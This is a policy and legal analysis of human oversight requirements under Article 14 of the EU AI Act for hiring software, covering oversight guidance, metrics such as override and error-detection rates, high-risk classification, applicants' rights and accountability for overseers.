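Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has tried to divide the work more clearly in its guide to Article 14. The provider supplies the oversight measures and the deployer implements them. The deployer decides how much the system may do on its own in the deployer's business, and the provider builds the technical means for that choice. The deployer should also run acceptance tests before using the system, to check that it supports what the Act requires.

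AESIA suggests 32 items of documentation and assigns 20 to the provider, 11 to the deployer and one, on biometric identification, to both. An inspector could tell from the list whose document is missing. But complete documentation from both would not show that the arrangement works when a recruiter uses the program. For that, the employer would have to tell the provider how its recruiters did, and the provider would have to change the screen if the recruiters could not find the errors.

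An employer can become the provider if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, as Data Protection Report points out, and it then has nobody else to rely on. It needs technical documentation for a product it may not have developed, which is harder to compile afterwards than during development. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how the Act divides responsibility among the firms in a supply chain.

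### Checklists and tests

An authority could check the arrangement between the software company and the employer by going through a checklist or running an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the choice between the two as a dilemma.

A checklist would turn Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick. Langer and colleagues give examples such as whether the overseer knows that people tend to overtrust AI, whether she has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. Auditors already work this way with ordinary software, so the method is cheap and familiar. However, a firm could tick every item and still have a recruiter who catches no errors. One could also keep adding items, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of her shift. It is unclear how often an auditor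 should repeat the exercise, or whether evidence of a failure should trigger a new one.

The alternative is to test real overseers. They would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the right decisions. Researchers could also compare designs, for example by giving two groups of recruiters different explanations of the same scores. These tests would provide direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion.

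The results may also not carry over to another setting. Someone who monitors autonomous vehicles needs to stay alert for hours, while a recruiter may need training in moral reasoning. Even within one firm, it is uncertain whether a software update or a change of staff requires a new test.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a test when the checklist result is unclear. This would save money, but it could miss the firms that most need testing. A firm with a well-organised file and ineffective reviewers would get a clear result on the checklist. It would be safer to choose firms for testing by the harm their systems could do, and to add some at random.

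Neither method settles which decisions are fair, and measuring awareness of automation bias requires expertise in psychology.

Langer and colleagues expect the lack of testable standards to cause two opposite problems. Small businesses without a compliance department may hesitate to use AI because they cannot tell whether they comply. Yet almost any arrangement could pass, because a firm can argue afterwards that it chose the best possible option. A firm's evidence would be more credible, and this argument harder to make, if the firm wrote down in advance how many errors its reviewers should catch and what it would do if they caught fewer.

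This short position paper reports no experiment and does not estimate what testing would cost. Some tests might be cheaper than it implies. An employer could give its recruiters fifty old applications, some with known mistakes, and count how many mistakes each recruiter finds. This would not meet research standards, but it would identify a recruiter who finds none.

### Why the override rate is not enough

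Many firms will prefer to use figures their systems already collect. The obvious one is the override rate, the share of decisions that the reviewer changes. The following invented example shows how this rate can mislead.

A hiring program makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. Two reviewers each check the same 1,000 decisions separately.

| | No reviewer | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
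| Decisions overridden | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 50 | 50 − 10 + 20 = **60** | 50 − 22 + 3 = **31** |

Reviewer A overrides 3% of the program's decisions and Reviewer B overrides 2.5%. A leaves more wrong decisions than the program would have made alone, while B removes more than a third of the program's wrong decisions. If the employer used the override rate as its evidence, A would look like the more active overseer.

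The error detection rate, the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches, is a better measure. It is 20% for A and 44% for B. But it can also mislead, because it ignores correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Suppose Reviewer C overrides 200 decisions, correcting 45 errors and making 155 correct decisions wrong. C has the highest detection rate of the three, at 90%, but leaves 160 wrong decisions.

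The EDPS lists both rates in its checklist as examples of performance indicators for oversight. It also recommends measuring how oversight affects the quality of decisions, which would expose A and C where the two rates alone would not.

To find out whether a reviewer is helping, the employer needs to check only the decisions that the reviewer changed, not all 1,000. If a colleague who has seen neither the program's decision nor the reviewer's goes through A's 30 files, she will find 10 corrections and 20 new mistakes, so A has added a net 10 wrong decisions. The same check on B's 25 files shows a net improvement of 19. This method works only if the colleague's own judgment is reliable, and it takes little work because most decisions are never overridden.

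The files that the reviewers left unchanged contain the errors they missed, 40 in A's case and 28 in B's. The EDPS recommends auditing a sample of the logs and gives 10% as an example. If an auditor drew 100 finished decisions at random for each reviewer, she would expect to find about six wrong ones for A and three for B. These numbers are so small that, in roughly one comparison out of five, A's sample would by chance contain no more errors than B's. An employer with few decisions to sample would learn more by planting applications with known mistakes.

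A high override rate may also come from the system rather than the reviewer. The EDPS regards frequent intervention as a sign that the system is deficient, and holds that nobody should put such a system into production until its risks are under control. A rate of 20% could therefore come from an excellent recruiter correcting a bad program or a bad recruiter overriding a good one. The figure can't support any claim about oversight until someone examines the files behind it.

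### Guidance and standards

Firms looking for an official answer have several documents to choose from, none of them binding.

AESIA's guide comes closest to recommending a test with real overseers. It proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes so that the deployer can see whether people notice them. In AESIA's example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose because of abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it for testing and training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a deliberate error in normal use could lead to a real one.

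The documentation AESIA suggests is less demanding than the test. It includes manuals that describe the forced-error mode, but no record of how people performed in it. A hospital could therefore complete the paperwork without showing that its doctors had caught any wrong doses.

AESIA states that people must have control over a system to oversee it effectively. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends a human in the loop, who validates each action. It is wary of a human on the loop, which its guide defines as someone who can reverse an action afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to undo. For most systems, this advice goes further than Article 14. An employer that followed it would still have to show that its recruiter did more than click "approve".

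The EDPS checklist contains more about overseers' working conditions and performance. It includes a maximum workload for each shift and the power to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. Organisations should test how operators decide without the system's help and record how often operators disagree with one another. They should also plant anomalies regularly, as long as this harms neither operators' performance nor the people affected, and measure how accurately and quickly operators respond.

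An organisation that did all this would have much of the evidence needed to show that oversight reduces harm. However, the EDPS sets no pass mark, such as a minimum share of planted errors that operators must catch. The form is not a compliance test, so a private employer can use its items but cannot cite a good result as proof that it meets Article 14.

Researchers have also tried to translate the Act into checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) interprets Article 14 as requiring that systems operate under "meaningful human control" and that ultimate responsibility stay with human operators. Article 14 contains neither the phrase nor a rule on ultimate responsibility. This interpretation might seem to require a more demanding standard of proof.

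The seven checks are less demanding than the phrase suggests. Three cover whether an operator can take over, whether operators can supervise and intervene, and whether the organisation has documented its oversight. Another three cover users' consent, their preferences and their ability to switch AI functions off, none of which is among the abilities in Article 14. The last covers tamper-evident logs. None covers automation bias or how much time a reviewer has.

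Buscemi and colleagues distinguish "controls", which check processes and documents, from "tests", which measure how a system behaves. All seven of their oversight checks are controls, whereas their checks for technical robustness include tests such as exposing the system to extreme loads and simulated attacks. They do not claim that their list is exhaustive, and a test of overseers could be added. But although they refer to meaningful human control, a firm could assemble the evidence for their oversight checks without observing a single human decision. The checks also omit the central idea in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, that a system must respond to the relevant human reasons.

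The European standards bodies are still drafting the document that could matter most to providers, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the finished standard, providers that follow it will benefit from the usual presumption of conformity.

Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the standard was a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The standards bodies were aiming to complete the set in the last quarter of the year and had agreed to shorten the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts. In May, the standard was not among the three that Data Protection Report listed as having been released for comment. According to the European Parliament, it was still in development in October.

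Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that EN 18286, the quality-management standard that appeared in October, carries a presumption of conformity with Article 17, not with the oversight requirements. A software company that follows the standard perfectly would still have to prove by other means that people can oversee its product.

| Document | What it offers on oversight | Status |
|---|---|---|
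| AESIA's guide | Division of tasks, forced-error mode and 32 items of documentation | Not binding; revised in December 2025, with an update promised after the Digital Omnibus |
| EDPS checklist | Working conditions, performance indicators and planted anomalies | Self-assessment form for EU institutions, May 2026 |
| Buscemi and colleagues' mapping | Seven checks on processes and documents | Academic proposal, 2025 |
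| prEN 18229-1 | Possible presumption of conformity | Still in development in October 2026 |

Waiting for the standard is risky. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. If prEN 18229-1 is late again, the maker of a hiring program will still have to comply from 2 December 2027. Employers will also have to prove the recruiter's training and support by other means, because the standard does not cover Article 26.

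### Can a reviewer take a system out of the high-risk class?

A firm does not have to prove any of this if its system is not high-risk, so it might argue that its hiring program only advises a recruiter, who makes the final decision.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, weaken this argument. According to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), classification under the draft depends mainly on how much the system actually influences employment decisions. A system does not necessarily leave the high-risk class because a person formally makes the final decision. A CV-ranking program could therefore be high-risk even if a recruiter signs every rejection.

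The reviewer still matters, because the Act exempts some systems with sensitive uses from the high-risk rules. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* summarises the four conditions, any of which may justify an exemption. The table adds an invented hiring example for each.

| Condition | Possible example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | It converts CVs into a common format |
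| It improves the result of a completed human activity | It corrects the language of a recruiter's finished report |
| It detects patterns or deviations without replacing or influencing the human assessment | It shows, after the decisions, that a recruiter has become stricter over time |
| It does preparatory work for an assessment | It files applications under the right vacancy |

In each example, the recruiter assesses the applicants and the program has little or no influence on the assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so a program that scores applicants on their personal characteristics stays high-risk no matter who reviews the scores.

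The AI Act and the GDPR require different evidence. An employer that wants to keep a rejection outside Article 22 of the GDPR has to show that its recruiter had a real influence on it, while a provider that wants to keep its program outside the AI Act's high-risk rules has to show that the program had hardly any influence. A recruiter who studies each score, weighs it against the application and often disagrees may satisfy the GDPR test. The program would still influence her decisions, so Article 14 of the AI Act would apply.

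The draft also limits how far a provider can avoid the high-risk class through careful wording. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which includes what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If a company's terms of service exclude high-risk uses but its advertising promotes them, the exclusion does not count. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar rule for products such as machinery and toys, which can still be high-risk even if the manufacturer is allowed to check them itself instead of using an outside body.

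These guidelines are not final. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The Legal 500 still described them as a draft on 12 November. The Commission has moved faster on transparency. Its guidelines on Article 50 appeared in the Official Journal the same day, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026).

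Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow them. The guidelines cover only classification and leave the requirements to the Commission's other guidelines, so they will not explain how to prove effective oversight.

### The incentive to claim a reviewer

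Some firms will say that a person is involved if they can gain from it, whether or not the person makes a difference. Wilson and colleagues trace part of this incentive to the GDPR, under which claiming to have a human reviewer can relieve an employer of duties to applicants. They add that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave firms another reason to describe a system as having a human in the loop without explaining what the human did.

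Commercial incentives have the same effect, because customers and applicants find the phrase reassuring. An employer could truthfully advertise that an experienced recruiter checks every decision and overrode 30 of them last month, even if that recruiter is Reviewer A and applicants as a group would have fared better without her.

The draft guidelines reduce one part of the incentive, since a nominal reviewer would no longer be a reliable way around the high-risk rules. They do not change the GDPR, under which the Uber ruling already requires a firm to substantiate its claim. Providers also still have a reason to mention a reviewer in their manuals. Once the instructions say that a recruiter must review each rejection, the employer has to provide a recruiter to do so, and the provider can blame the employer if the recruiter misses an error.

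Wilson and colleagues suggest asking, whenever someone mentions a human in the loop, what effect that person has and whether there is any evidence of it. They regard the claim as probable humanwashing if the person has no evident effect on the decisions. They do not suggest a penalty. Their questions would wrongly flag some honest firms whose careful recruiters had no errors to find, but such a firm could still offer evidence by planting mistakes in a test and reporting how many its recruiters caught.

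An authority could also compare what a firm tells different audiences. An employer might assure the data protection authority that its recruiters use their own judgment, while its managers report that the program has cut the time per application to 36 seconds. A software company might call its scores purely advisory in the technical file but promise customers that they will no longer need to read most CVs. An inspector could use such contradictions to decide which claims to test first, though they do not prove that oversight is ineffective.

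## What each reading protects for the people affected

Evidence that satisfies an inspector may not help an applicant who was turned down for a job. How much oversight helps her depends on its purpose. The AI Act's stated purpose for oversight is to reduce risk. Writers on oversight add autonomy, dignity and fairness, and each requires something different of the overseer.

### What oversight is for

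If the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, the method does not matter in itself. An employer could rely on a recruiter who reads every application or on an auditor who studies the results each month, and should choose whichever prevents more harm.

Autonomy usually means self-determination, and a hiring decision affects that of both the recruiter and the applicant. The recruiter keeps hers if she can overrule the program. The applicant gains little from this power unless she can influence how the recruiter uses it, so she needs a chance to make her case. The GDPR's right to human intervention on request comes closer to giving her that chance than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act.

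Meeting the objection from dignity requires a person to consider the applicant as an individual before the decision takes effect. Even an accurate audit does not meet this requirement, and neither does a recruiter who clicks through 400 names.

Fairness has several meanings, and the AI Act does little to clarify which one applies. According to *Better together*, the Act mentions fairness only five times in 144 pages and never defines it in a binding provision. One recital connects it with equal access, gender equality and the absence of discrimination. *Better together* adds two meanings, accountability and empathy.

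Fairness as accountability requires someone to answer for an unfair outcome. An AI system cannot compensate a victim because it has no legal personality, and the threat of a penalty does not deter it. Empathy matters when a rule fits someone's circumstances badly. A marking program records that a student is failing, but a teacher who talks to him may learn that he is looking after his siblings and give him more time.

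Neither argument is conclusive. A company can pay compensation without having a person oversee the program, so accountability may require an organisation that can be held responsible more than it requires an overseer. Empathy may also favour some applicants over others, since a recruiter may sympathise most easily with people like herself. An employer could write down which circumstances count, but the list would bring back some of the rigidity that empathy was meant to reduce.

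| Purpose | What the overseer must be able to do | Would a monthly audit be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk | Whatever prevents the most harm | Yes, if nothing else prevents more |
| The applicant's autonomy | Hear her and reconsider | No |
| Dignity | Consider her case before the decision takes effect | No |
| Non-discrimination | Compare individuals as well as groups | For patterns, but not for every single case |
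| Accountability | Explain the outcome, having had the power to change it | Partly, since an audit can show who was responsible |
| Empathy | Learn about her circumstances and depart from the rule | No |

The Act also aims to increase public trust in AI, as Laux (2023) points out in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. He cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human can't do anything useful, the public's trust is misplaced and may harm them.

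### One wrong refusal, or a pattern

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to a company for traineeships, and 150 in each group are qualified. A program invites 100 women and 100 men to interview and wrongly rejects 60 qualified people in each group. The program read only the first page of one rejected woman's two-page CV and missed her work experience on the second.

Someone who oversees the system by comparing the two groups will find nothing wrong, because both have the same invitation rate and the same number of wrong rejections. The program therefore satisfies group fairness, which requires similar outcomes for different groups. But it fails individual fairness, which requires similar results for people with the same attributes, because a woman with the same experience on a one-page CV got an interview.

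An auditor could learn that the program makes mistakes by reading a sample of rejections instead of comparing totals. If she read 80 of the 800, chosen at random, she would expect to find about 12 wrong ones. That would be a good reason to repair the program, but this applicant's file would have only a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample.

A recruiter who read every rejected application would probably notice the second page at once if her screen showed the CV and not just the score. Reading all 800 would take 40 hours at three minutes per file. An employer that cares only about total harm might spend those hours fixing the program instead, which would help later applicants more but would not help this one.

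Now suppose the program reads both pages correctly but gives slightly lower scores to people who have worked part-time, although part-time work is irrelevant to the traineeship. It invites 80 women and 120 men.

| | Balanced program | Program that penalises part-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Women invited | 100 of 500 (20%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |
| Men invited | 100 of 500 (20%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |
| What the totals show | No difference | Women's rate is two-thirds of men's |
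| What a single rejected file shows | A missing page | A plausible reason |

Each woman who narrowly misses an interview has less recent full-time experience than someone who gets one. A recruiter could accept that as a reason for rejecting any one of them. The gap in the totals is much more suspicious, because chance alone would produce one that wide in fewer than one round in a hundred.

Keeping an informal count would not help the recruiter much. If she handled 50 files, half from women, the program would invite four women and six men on average. In roughly three such batches out of ten, it would invite at least as many women as men. In the doctoral thesis outline *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, Baldini reports a preliminary finding that overseers often struggle to detect subtle or systematic bias. Laux suggests that an auditor may need advanced statistical training more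 than expertise in the field itself.

The auditor also needs the right data. Most employers know which applicants are women, but few know applicants' ethnic origin. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, extending this permission beyond high-risk systems expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but a provider cannot foresee every workplace where its system will be used. *Better together* therefore argues that overseers need to know which people and places the system will affect.

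Correcting the program would not by itself help the women it has already rejected. About 20 of them would have had an interview without the penalty, but the employer would have to score the old applications again to find out which ones. Reviewing each decision and reviewing the whole system protect different people. Under Article 14, providers must make both possible, but the article does not require the employer to do either.

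### What the applicant can ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act gives the applicant no express right to human intervention, and the GDPR may give her one only if no human was meaningfully involved in rejecting her. The AI Act does allow her to seek an explanation and lodge a complaint.

Under Article 86, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people have a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on output from a system with one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

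Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, which is its main advantage for the applicant. If a recruiter rejects her after studying the program's score, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but she can still ask for an explanation under Article 86. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and EU or national law may restrict it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have a limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

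An explanation would probably help the woman with the two-page CV. If the employer tells her the program found too little work experience, she can see the mistake, because she knows what is on her second page. But the employer may explain the rejection and still uphold it, since Article 86 requires neither a review nor a reversal.

The applicant who worked part-time is in a worse position. The employer can truthfully tell her that others had more recent full-time experience, but she cannot learn from that explanation that the criterion caused women to lose more interviews than men.

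The explanation may also be inaccurate. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, distinguishes models simple enough for someone to trace each step from complex ones, for which engineers use separate methods to estimate which inputs mattered. Explanations of complex models are therefore only approximations, and he concludes that they are not a reliable basis for identifying or overturning unfair decisions. This is a serious problem for someone who has to find a hidden fault in the model, but less so for an applicant who can compare the stated reason with her own CV.

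BEUC, a European federation of consumer organisations, argues that an explanation should let people recognise breaches of the AI Act, including a lack of effective oversight. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a GDPR case about a woman whom an algorithm had judged too financially unreliable for a phone contract. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and BEUC argues that Article 86 of the AI Act should have a similar meaning. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request.

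BEUC's argument has some support in a recital, quoted by Springlex (2024), under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But BEUC goes further, saying consumers should be able to request human intervention whenever an AI-based decision may significantly affect them, a right that Article 86 does not contain.

An applicant with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, gives the same right to any natural or legal person, so a trade union or a women's organisation could complain about the pattern in the traineeship decisions, which no single applicant can see.

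Under Article 85, the authority must take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, but the article does not require it to decide the applicant's case or order an interview. The applicant also has to allege a breach of the Act, and a wrong rejection is not necessarily a breach. A complaint that the recruiter had no authority to overrule the program would be stronger than one that the recruiter made a mistake.

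Even finding the right authority may be difficult. The European Commission's AI Office supervises some systems built on general-purpose models, while national authorities deal with most others. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the Office may pass a complaint on to a national authority. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in July 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed authorities for certain systems.

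The women who lost interviews because of part-time work may find equality law more useful than the AI Act, since it lets a court award compensation. They would still need figures that the employer holds.

A third safeguard applies before anyone is rejected. As adopted in 2024, Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must cover, including:

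- which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm it could do to them;
- how the deployer will carry out human oversight under the provider's instructions;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

For hiring software, the duty to make this assessment covers public bodies and private firms that provide public services. Ordinary companies do not have to make one, although banks must for credit scoring and insurers must for pricing life or health cover. A woman who applies for a job at a city council therefore has a safeguard that she would lack at a private software firm.

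The assessment is better suited to finding patterns than single mistakes. A council that listed part-time workers among the affected groups might compare invitation rates from the start. But Article 27 requires only a description of the oversight measures, not evidence that they work. The council must send the results to the authority and update them when circumstances change, but the article does not require it to show them to applicants.

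None of these safeguards helps an applicant much yet. The European Commission explained in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* slides (2025) that Article 86 would have no practical effect while the rules for classifying high-risk systems were on hold. The Commission was describing its own proposal, but the adopted amendment also postpones those rules, until December 2027 for hiring systems.

### Who takes the blame

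A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside absorb less of the impact. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) applies the term to the person closest to an automated system when it fails. That person takes the blame despite having had little control over what the system did, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand. They made fatal mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice in such conditions. An account that blames only the pilots leaves out the people who designed the aircraft's automation and the pilots' training.

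*Better together* cites Elish on both difficulties, the loss of skill and the sudden handover, and criticises the AI Act for ignoring handovers. It also calls the appointed overseers the last and weakest link in the chain. The provider chooses most of the technical measures without knowing the workplace. The Act requires the provider to monitor the system after sale, but not to cooperate with the deployer before first use. *Better together* therefore argues that the deployer should define and test the overseers' tasks before assigning them to anyone.

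Suppose the woman with the two-page CV complains, and the company discovers that the recruiter approved her rejection in 36 seconds. If it reprimands the recruiter but leaves the program unchanged, the next applicant with a two-page CV will lose her interview too. The first woman may be satisfied that someone has answered for the mistake, but the company will not have addressed why the program could not read a second page.

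The AI Act itself does not make the recruiter liable, because its duties fall on the provider and the deployer. She is more likely to become a crumple zone through disciplinary action or bad publicity. But she deserves some of the blame if she approved the rejection without looking, despite having the full CV, enough time and the authority to reverse it. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility offer a way to distinguish an overseer who deserves blame from a scapegoat.

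### Overseeing the overseers

Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. A recruiter may be bored or short of time, and an outside auditor may go easy on a company that could hire him again.

His remedy comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and independent courts. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve principles into six for human oversight and applies them to two kinds of overseer. First-degree overseers can influence the initial decision, such as a recruiter weighing a program's score. Second-degree overseers review decisions afterwards through audits or appeals. In the traineeship example, an appeal could correct the missing page, and an audit could uncover the penalty for part-time work.

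Laux has public institutions mainly in mind, so the table applies his principles to a city council that uses a hiring program.

| Principle | What the council might do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Test whether its recruiters catch errors before relying on them | People disagree about which outcomes are fair |
| Periodical mandates | Change its outside auditor every few years | A new auditor knows the system less well |
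| Collective decisions | Have a panel decide doubtful cases | Groups can polarise or amplify their members' errors |
| Limited competence of institutions | Let a second body check the auditor | The second body may have less expertise |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let applicants appeal and go to court | Applicants need to know how the oversight worked |
| Transparency | Publish its test results and say what its recruiters really do | The information must make sense to laypeople |

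Laux expects the principles to improve incentives, but he is less confident about competence. Rotating auditors, for instance, may protect their independence but leave them less experienced. He also thinks two people are almost always too few for a group to judge better than its members would alone. If the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches is meant to increase competence, it should therefore require a third person. Two may be enough if the aim is to make it harder for a corrupt or careless person to act alone.

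One objection is that every overseer needs another. Laux proposes that several bodies of similar competence check one another, perhaps in competition. But companies that choose their own auditors might prefer lenient ones, the problem that rotating auditors is supposed to solve. Competition would work better if someone other than the audited company chose the auditor.

Accountability could also make the moral crumple zone worse. Laux raises the possibility of liability claims against overseers who fail through intent or negligence, like the malpractice claims doctors already face. A recruiter who risked a lawsuit might read more carefully, but she might also take the blame for a program she could not understand, unless the law made her liability depend on whether her employer had given her the means to oversee it.

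Distrust has drawbacks for the overseers as well. Recruiters who know that their employer regularly tests and replaces them may feel less responsible for the result, or may avoid any decision that an auditor could question. Laux also acknowledges that his principles could turn into a contest between people and machines, which the machine might win. He rejects that conclusion because he sees the essence of oversight as keeping technology under human control. An employer that valued oversight only for reducing risk would find the conclusion harder to reject.

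The principles are also harder to apply to private firms, because applicants cannot vote out a company's managers the way voters can remove a council that ignores its own audits. A company could still set up appeals and independent audits voluntarily, or agree on them with its workers' representatives. Laux also wants the technical standards under the AI Act to require firms to disclose how well their overseers perform. Without such a rule, a rejected applicant cannot know whether the recruiter who approved her rejection usually catches the program's mistakes.
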